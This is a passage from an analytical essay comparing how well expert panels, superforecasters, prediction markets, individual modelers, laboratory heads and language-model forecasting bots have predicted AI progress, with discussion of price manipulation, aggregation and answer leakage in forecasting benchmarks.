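| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 |

The gap is between prices pushed up and prices pushed down, so a single push still moved the price by about half the gap, or 2.8 points, after 60 days. An error of that size adds less than 0.001 to a Brier score, so a platform could have an excellent record even after many such pushes. Each push cost at most about $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move.

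Their model may explain why other traders undo only part of a push. Traders with limited money won't stake all of it to correct a five-point error. In a simulation with eleven equally rich traders whose beliefs run evenly from 0% to 100%, the price moves only about 40% of the way back. Traders may also treat the price as evidence, so a push can shift the beliefs of the people who should correct it. For example, someone whose private estimate is 20%, but who gives the market price equal weight, will believe 35% when the price is 50% and 37.5% when a push raises it to 55%.

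Pushing a market's price should matter less when traders can see another estimate. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, traders undid 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, though that difference is only weakly significant. They undid 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in markets with fewer. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so something else about the markets could explain the differences.

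They repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange their winnings for dollars, and moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap again shrank but remained six days later, when Manifold closed these markets. Real money didn't prevent manipulation, although the sample was too small to show whether it made much difference.

Other attempts to move prices have faded much faster. When Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* describes an election price that jumped from below 41 cents to nearly 49 and quickly fell back. An eight-point jump in a famous market is easy to notice, whereas a five-point change in a market with 27 traders, the average in the main experiment, looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.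 Most AI questions attract less attention than a presidential election, so the Manifold result is probably the better guide for them.

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports experiments in which managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they ignored useful information in the market price.

### Disclosure, outside rulings and public bets

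Forecasters can at least disclose their stakes: shares, employer, funding and earlier forecasts on the same question. One sceptic of prediction markets, writing in Asterisk, says that he runs a company selling AI forecasts, which might replace these markets. Disclosure helps readers decide which claims to check, but not how much to adjust a forecast, because most stakes could bias it in either direction.

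Having outsiders rule on how questions resolve would help both panels and markets. AI Digest could have written the persuasion question so that, if OpenAI dropped the category, named outside experts would apply the 2023 definition to OpenAI's best model. That takes more work than reading a company's website, and the experts might need access that OpenAI could refuse, but it would have removed the easiest way for a question to disappear. When someone may have manipulated a price, readers can compare it with prices on other platforms and look at open offers as well as the last trade.

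Modelers could also bet on their own forecasts. Suppose someone publishes a 50% chance of a milestone but privately believes 30%. If they promise to buy up to 10,000 contracts from anyone at 45p each, and each contract pays £1 if the milestone happens, they should expect to lose 15p per contract, or up to £1,500 in total. That would discourage an independent researcher from exaggerating but would hardly affect someone with £1 million in laboratory shares. Insider trading rules also prohibit many laboratory employees from making such a bet in public.

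An internal market avoids that prohibition. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all experimented with one, according to Asterisk. A laboratory's staff could bet against each other on the results of its next safety tests, using confidential information with their employer's permission. The laboratory could then publish the prices without the evidence behind them. It would have to commit before trading began, preferably through an outside auditor, to publishing every price, so that it couldn't release only the reassuring ones.

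## Who has forecast AI progress better?

No laboratory has published prices from an internal market, so any comparison has to rely on public forecasts. One large set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or other risks. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

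Four of those concerned AI's performance on tests. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the results that occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
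| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. If the questions were independent, those factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But faster progress in language models probably raised all four results, so the four questions together provide little more evidence than one would.

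The experts may also expect more progress in their own fields. The median climate expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters said $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated carbon dioxide capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Optimism helped the AI experts but hurt the climate experts. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy.

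The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, a large gain. A sample of educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. Yet the median forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A trend line would have helped less with the Olympiad, because AI had no earlier medals to extrapolate from.

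FRI had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on human extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so they were a weak test of anyone's understanding of it. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

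### A crowd of AI enthusiasts

According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey in early 2025 came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The last column below shows the median respondent's predicted change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is a perfect forecast.

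| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Predicted share of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
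| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

These forecasts were good on benchmarks but poor on real-world outcomes. Part of the revenue underestimate came from the survey, which gave respondents a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was probably nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

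Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The expert panel since 2025

FRI's current panel, LEAP, had 339 experts when it published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Most of its questions are about 2030 or later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the earlier ones with events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. Together with FRI's own reports, his comparison gives this record:

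| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, soon after the December 2025 survey |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

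The programming result looks the worst. In FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out below the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the forecast of 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in all, so the new model added only two to the total. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, though, which would be hard to explain by luck on two problems.

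FrontierMath allows a rough comparison of the panel with the AI Digest crowd. In early 2025, the median AI Digest respondent forecast a score of 40% by the end of that year and was almost exactly right. In August, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. So most panelists gave lower forecasts than the median AI Digest respondent, even though they had eight more months of information and were forecasting for a year later. AI reached 94% by September 2026. The panel may have been less familiar with the benchmark, since it includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists.

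LEAP's superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than its experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, FRI asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since the first survey, superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts have. The ranking from the 2022 tournament may therefore be out of date.

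### Metaculus and the markets

Metaculus forecasters have made some good forecasts. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a median 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. By November 2025, forecasters on isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) gave a substantial 38% chance that AI would solve the next of these problems. But in June 2026, Metaculus forecasters still had a median date of December 2035 on the question that required an independent AI and a peer-reviewed proof.

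They may also have underestimated AI's forecasting ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on 20 August, with 661 points to the best human's 621. That lead doesn't establish that a bot won, and even a win wouldn't prove the estimate too low, because events with a 15% chance sometimes happen.

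There is less evidence on how well real-money markets forecast AI capabilities, and their errors seem to run in the opposite direction from the panels'. In the study of a million forecasts, probabilities for technology were too high, and people who bought technology longshots on Polymarket lost about a fifth of their money. This is probably because these contracts often depend on whether a company will do something by a certain date, and companies are often late. A trader could be right to bet against a launch next month and still underestimate what the model will be able to do. Neither result shows whether markets would have forecast benchmark scores better or worse than the panels did.

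### Modelers who grade themselves

AI 2027 is the best-documented forecast by a small team, because the team wrote down dated numbers and then checked them. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the first three results in the table, and Todd gives the last.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
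| Leading laboratory worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | about $65bn |

The project's overall grade, 65% of the predicted pace, depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They prefer the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative. The later estimate, also 75%, came from new data, and Todd now puts the range at 70–90%.

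They also found a mistake in a graph they had published with the scenario. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their old model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. They later decided that AI had been speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had thought, so the scenario had started from too high a number, which accounts for part of its error on research speed.

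Todd notes that AI 2027 described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. Treating the scenario as their median therefore makes them look more overconfident than they were. Even so, it was unusually accurate for a scenario that dated nearly every event.

Other individual records are harder to score. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead, finds AI revenue well below what he outlined, and leaves open his forecast of AGI by 2027. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the report gave no probabilities, readers can't tell whether its 48% hit rate is good. That rate would be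 excellent if each forecast had a 20% chance of coming true, but terrible if each had an 80% chance.

### Did METR's trend do better?

People who extrapolated METR's time horizon did better than most panels but somewhat underestimated progress. Cotra, who had finished third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she expected the true figure to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Todd forecast six hours at the stricter 80% success rate, about twice what most of LEAP's panel forecast, and in October his forecast seemed on track.

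METR's trend can be accurate and still mislead people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes there. Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. By Naam's estimates from the company data, AI reliably completed tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the trend's horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

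Some of the gap may come from the 80% threshold. If one real task in ten is impossible as assigned, an AI has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. But impossible tasks can't easily explain why OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. METR's benchmark uses tasks that a computer can grade, and real work is messier, so a forecaster who predicted METR's number correctly may still have been wrong about how soon AI could replace a colleague.

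### Laboratory heads

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three misses for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human. The site is small and anonymous, and it picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which probably makes these forecasters look worse than they were. Its verdicts are also debatable. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo made a prediction similar to Altman's, that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, and judged it fairly accurate.

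Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, or between a third and all of the pace they predicted. That range overlaps with AI 2027's grade. However, the rule is one person's impression, and the leaders rarely gave probabilities that anyone could score.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that 10,000 AI agents using an unreleased model showed that the equations can "blow up", and that the result passed a formal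 check in Lean. The work took 88 hours and cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

An event that forecasters gave a 5% chance happened twice within about ten weeks. If the question resolves as yes, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. The second proof is only weak additional evidence against the forecasters, because the same improvement in AI probably made both proofs possible.

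The 5% was less sceptical than it sounds, since it covered only about half a year. The table converts several forecasts into a yearly chance, assuming that the chance stays constant until the deadline:

| Forecast | Date made | Stated forecast | Chance per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, median | December 2024 | 50% by 2054 | 2% |
| Todd | August 2025 | 7% by end of 2027 | 3% |
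| LEAP's median expert | September 2025 | 20% by end of 2030 | 4% |
| Manifold market | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | 8% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030 | 8% |
| Mayland, superforecaster | September 2025 | 40% by end of 2030 | 9% |
| Top forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by end of 2026 | 10% |

Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have assigned more of the probability to later years, so the longer forecasts implied an even lower chance for 2026. The comparison is also slightly unfair to LEAP and Metaculus, whose questions require more than a correct proof. Still, what happened looks surprising given any of the numbers in the last column.

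Demis Hassabis came closest. His forecast of a year to a year and a half from January 2025 influenced Mayland, according to Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. OpenAI's announcement came after about 20 months, so he missed by about two months. However, he was forecasting his own company's progress, and a rival announced the result first. In March 2026, a small group of Manifold traders gave DeepMind's team only a 13% chance of publishing the result in time. They had good reason to doubt that team, but one laboratory's low odds were weak evidence about whether anyone would solve the problem.

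### Conservatism, selection or bad luck?

Panels and surveys mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, while AI 2027 and the laboratory heads mostly overestimated it. Todd describes two mistakes that could have led many forecasters to underestimate progress in the same way. One arose in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

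He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 8% after another year, while one who keeps doubling expects 16%. If most of a panel makes the first forecast, taking the median doesn't remove the error.

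Caution usually helps forecasters. It would have improved the tournament's climate forecasts, and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Raising every AI forecast in response to the AI misses would probably make some too high, as the AI Digest crowd's forecast of public concern was.

Lists of failures also exaggerate the problem, because people who compile them look for surprises. Todd and Alexander both include the Millennium Prize forecast, but a correct 1% forecast for July 2025 doesn't make an interesting example. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but says that some experts see no problem.

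The timing of results adds a less obvious bias. A forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 can be proved too low as early as March, but it can't be proved too high until December. Suppose forecasters are too low on 50 of 100 such questions and too high on the other 50. By the middle of the year, AI might have passed 25 of the low forecasts. A tally at that point would show 25 underestimates and no overestimates, even though the forecasters have no bias. This applies to three of the four LEAP results above, because their deadlines are at the end of 2026, but it can't explain the tournament's misses or the size of the gap on FrontierMath.

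Bad luck is hard to rule out with only one year of results. If forecasters are well calibrated, the probabilities they give to results at least as high as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Over four independent questions, those probabilities would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about 0.1% of the time, so the superforecasters' tournament record looks very unlikely to be bad luck. But if the four results always rose and fell together, the same averages would occur 25% and 10% of the time. The true chances are somewhere between these two sets of figures.

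The most likely explanation is that forecasters tend to be too conservative about capabilities, because similar misses recurred in 2022, 2025 and 2026 with different questions and partly different people. But a single long acceleration in AI could have caused all of these misses. If it ends, the sources that look best now could overshoot, because they mostly expected fast progress.

### What would a fair test need?

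Nobody has yet collected forecasts from a panel, a real-money market, a few named modelers and a laboratory head on the same AI questions on the same day. The date matters because the field moves quickly. Modelers who updated their model in November 2026 could use METR's report about Anthropic, which a panel surveyed in April could not. An organizer would have to fix the questions beforehand, collect everyone's probabilities, and publish no ranking until every deadline had passed. The comparison should also include a simple extrapolation of the trend, since the tournament's participants failed to beat it.

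The test would also need many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both sides answered the same questions, which removes differences in difficulty, and the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. But the margin varied so much between questions that this lead was only about a twelfth of its standard error. Confirming a lead that small would take roughly 600 times as many questions. The professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025, by contrast, was easily significant.

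More benchmarks wouldn't solve this. If the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, forty questions provide about as much information as two independent ones. The questions would have to cover hiring, accidents, laws and revenue as well as test scores, and include some where an unremarkable outcome is likely.

When many people make forecasts, some will look skilled by chance. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's running comparison of people and AI systems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none reliably beat the market prices they could see. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still have appeared to beat it in an ordinary 5% significance test. The same caution applies to individual successes. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted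 the progress in mathematics, but thousands of people make predictions about AI, and we hear about the ones that came true.

The contestants should also forecast at the same time, before the answers are known. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) promised a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Testing a model on questions that have already resolved is quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the answers often leaks into such tests. Modelers who fit equations to past benchmark scores have a milder form of the same advantage, so they should be judged only on scores that come out after they publish.

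## Can one language model replace the crowd?

Language models can be tested on far more forecasting questions than any panel, and they have begun to do well. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems. But the best AI forecasters combine many forecasts themselves, and some are given a market price before they answer, so a reader who asked one instead of consulting panels and markets could still be relying on a crowd.

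### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that the investment firm Bridgewater built in 2025. The system gives the same question to several copies of a language model, called agents. Each agent searches for news, reads the results, and decides what to search for next. It then writes out its reasoning and a probability. One agent may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong base rate, so their answers can differ a lot. A supervisor, another language model, reads the answers, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them. A formula then corrects the supervisor's probability.

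Agents need to search because a model's training data doesn't cover later events. In June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that the model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the market price for a release that year jumped to at least 95%. On ForecastBench, FRI's comparison of people and AI systems, letting the system search freely improved its Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. With only one batch of three queries and the weaker of two search services, the score was 0.122. Earlier studies may have found that searching didn't help because their searches were similarly limited.

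Bridgewater's team also tried having a model read all the drafts and choose a final number. This did worse than a simple average because the model gave outliers too much weight. Having the supervising model check facts worked better.

The final correction, Platt scaling, counteracts hedging. A language model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Platt scaling multiplies the forecast's log-odds by a constant, as extremizing does, and then adds a second constant. Both constants are fitted to past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus' bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions.

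The system from Cassi AI, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, works in a similar way. According to FRI, it breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi is a single modeler in that one company makes all the choices, but its system works more like a small panel.

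Most of the successful bots also combine forecasts. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 bot tournament, 86% of the prizewinners did so. Prizewinners used a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the other entrants. The top 15 bots still spent only about $1.40 per question.

### Parity with superforecasters

A program writes half of ForecastBench's questions from templates about data series, such as share prices. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. FRI announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. AI had already matched them on the data questions in May, and Cassi's system had now become the first AI system to pass the superforecasters' median on the market questions. FRI considers the market questions a better test of judgment, because models have an obvious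 advantage on the data questions from looking up data.

Cassi's lead was small. Dominus reports that on market questions in August, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on a scale where always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect forecasts get 100. Overall, the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

The human score is also old, since it comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that they had no questions in common with the latest models, so FRI has to adjust for question difficulty. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers.

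A reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained of the opposite, that the benchmark compares one model with a crowd's median. That isn't true of Cassi's entry, which is an ensemble. About eight superforecasters answered each question in 2024, so the July result mostly compares one small group with another. In mid-November, Alexander was still citing the July result, not the new round FRI had promised.

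Bridgewater claimed parity with superforecasters in 2025, when its system had a Brier score of 0.1076 on ForecastBench against their 0.1110. The system answered questions that had already resolved, so its searches could reveal the answers. For example, an agent asked whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024 might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article reporting that it had. Bridgewater's team estimates that 1.65% of search results leaked information like this. In a sample that people checked by hand, the team's program for finding leaks missed 9 of the 25 leaks. Leaked answers to just 3% of the questions would be enough to explain the system's entire lead.

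### Ten bots or 274?

Metaculus avoids leaks by asking about future events, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. According to Wilson, the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament trailed ten professionals by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals gave it 50%, the ten bots' average deficit matches giving it 49.9%, and the full team's deficit matches giving it 44%. In the four contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, even the best bots had lost by 9 to 20 points.

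In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked bots on 198 questions that professional forecasters hadn't answered and then tested the top ten on 99 others, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, so bots that were merely lucky on the first set would have had no advantage on the second. The best bot alone lost to the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

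Metaculus uses the team's median forecast on yes/no questions, so a few good bots have almost no influence once weaker ones outnumber them. Suppose ten good bots forecast 85% and 264 weaker ones give forecasts spread evenly between 40% and 80%. The median of all 274 is about 61%. If the event happens, adding the weaker bots lowers the team's score on that question by 33 points.

This is a strong argument for selecting forecasters before combining them, but it doesn't show that large crowds are bad. Bots are easy to copy, and many of the extra ones were much alike. Metaculus ran more than a third of the 173 bots in the spring tournament, all with the same prompt. A crowd of people with similar skill and separate sources could keep improving well beyond ten members.

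Choosing the best bots also requires many resolved questions. Metaculus could give its bots a new question every two hours, but no one can produce 198 resolved questions about AI catastrophe. The ten bots that best forecast ordinary news may not be the best at forecasting extinction.

Individual professionals are still hard to beat. Four of the ten professionals did better than every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots have done well against a wider field. In August, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

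### Is the model copying the market?

ForecastBench's market questions come with a market price, which is ten days old when forecasts are due. FRI found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this, and says the top systems may just be "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

A model can differ from many of the market prices and still have a correlation that high, because half of the benchmark's prices are within five points of 0% or 100%. Suppose half the prices are either 2% or 98%, in equal numbers, and the rest are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. A model that copied the first half exactly but typically differed from the rest by six points would have a correlation of 0.994. GPT-4.5 evidently relied heavily on the price, but its forecasts could still have been partly independent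 of it.

Dominus used a better test, asking what score a forecaster would get by simply repeating the price:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| FRI's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
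| Cassi | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the baseline models' apparent skill came from the market price in their prompts, and they would have scored better by repeating it unchanged. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecast that copied the price.

Cassi and the superforecasters did better than either kind of copying. They also beat the later price in separate tests (*p* = 0.004 and 0.017), although neither result remains significant after correcting for testing 527 forecasters. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which FRI had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

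The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. FRI told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the price on the due date because entrants have tools and can be expected to keep up with the news. It also publishes a leaderboard that excludes models given the price. This answers part of the objection, but outside companies don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can tell how much Cassi's system relies on prices.

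Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast briefly fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but someone who habitually rounds 92% up to 100% would have done just as well.

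Copying a good market price makes sense for a reader who only wants an accurate number. But the copied forecast adds nothing for someone who can already see the price, and copying is impossible when no market exists. The baseline models' 51.5 is a reason for caution about questions without a market, although those models also lacked the news searches that Cassi uses.

### When most traders use the same model

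Bots from different makers may also make the same mistakes because they use the same models. Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after the spring tournament. The ten best-placed respondents from outside Metaculus had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 gets a question wrong, a team of ten such bots will probably get it wrong too.

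Teams of two to ten bots got similar results, which fits this explanation. When errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten forecasters are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. But each bot added was also somewhat weaker than the last, which would limit the gains even if the errors were independent. A direct test would compare the bots' errors on the same questions. It would also need to measure human forecasters' errors, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

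Some bot makers look for models whose forecasts differ. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others. For the same reason, the forecasting company Mantic used an experimental ensemble that included a model it had trained itself.

The same problem could affect betting markets. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. Suppose traders with 80% of the money all rely on one language model, which gives an AI milestone a 10% chance, and everyone else believes the chance is 40%. The price is 16%, and the language model's forecast gets 80% of the weight even if thousands of people are trading.

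If the milestone happens, the independent traders' share of the money rises from 20% to 50%, and the price on a similar question will be 25%. A market can therefore correct a shared mistake after a few questions, but not on the first one, and after a catastrophe there may be no second question.

Copying has a different effect. Suppose the language model now gives the market price 90% of the weight and its own estimate of 10% the rest. The price *p* then has to satisfy

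*p* = 0.8 × (0.9*p* + 0.1 × 10%) + 0.2 × 40%,

which gives about 31%. By following the price, the model's users leave most of the influence to the independent traders. This is an improvement if those traders know more, but it also makes the price easier to move. If independent traders with 5% of the money raise their estimates by ten points, the price would normally rise by half a point. With this much copying, it rises by 1.8 points. A manipulator would benefit from the same effect.

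### Adding a model to a market price

Bridgewater's team also tested its system on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1106 compared with 0.1258 for the system. But *AIA Forecaster* reports that a combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

A worse forecaster can improve a better one if they make different mistakes. Let *w* be the weight on the model and *D* the average squared difference between its forecasts and the market's. The combination's Brier score is

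(1 − *w*) × 0.1106 + *w* × 0.1258 − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*.

The first two terms together rise as the model gets more weight, but the last term reduces the score when the two forecasts differ. Giving the model some weight helps if *D* is greater than 0.0152, the difference between the two scores. That corresponds to a typical disagreement of about 12 points. The table shows how much the model could help at different levels of disagreement.

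| Typical disagreement | Best weight on the model | Combined Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0% | 0.1106 |
| 15 points | 16% | 0.1100 |
| 20 points | 31% | 0.1068 |
| 25 points | 38% | 0.1017 |

If a model with this Brier score stays close to the market price, combining the two gains nothing. These weights are the best possible in hindsight, but a reader has to set them using earlier questions and will gain somewhat less.

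Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that leading models added almost no information beyond the price of a liquid market in 25 rounds of ForecastBench between 2024 and 2026, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much information, though only one round included them. Vaticinus is a forecasting firm, so it may have a commercial interest in the result.

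The two findings may be compatible. Bridgewater's system had several agents and a good news search, so it had access to information that a model working from the prompt alone did not. But Bridgewater's result came from past questions and may be partly due to leaked information. Its live test in August 2025 avoided that problem but included only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

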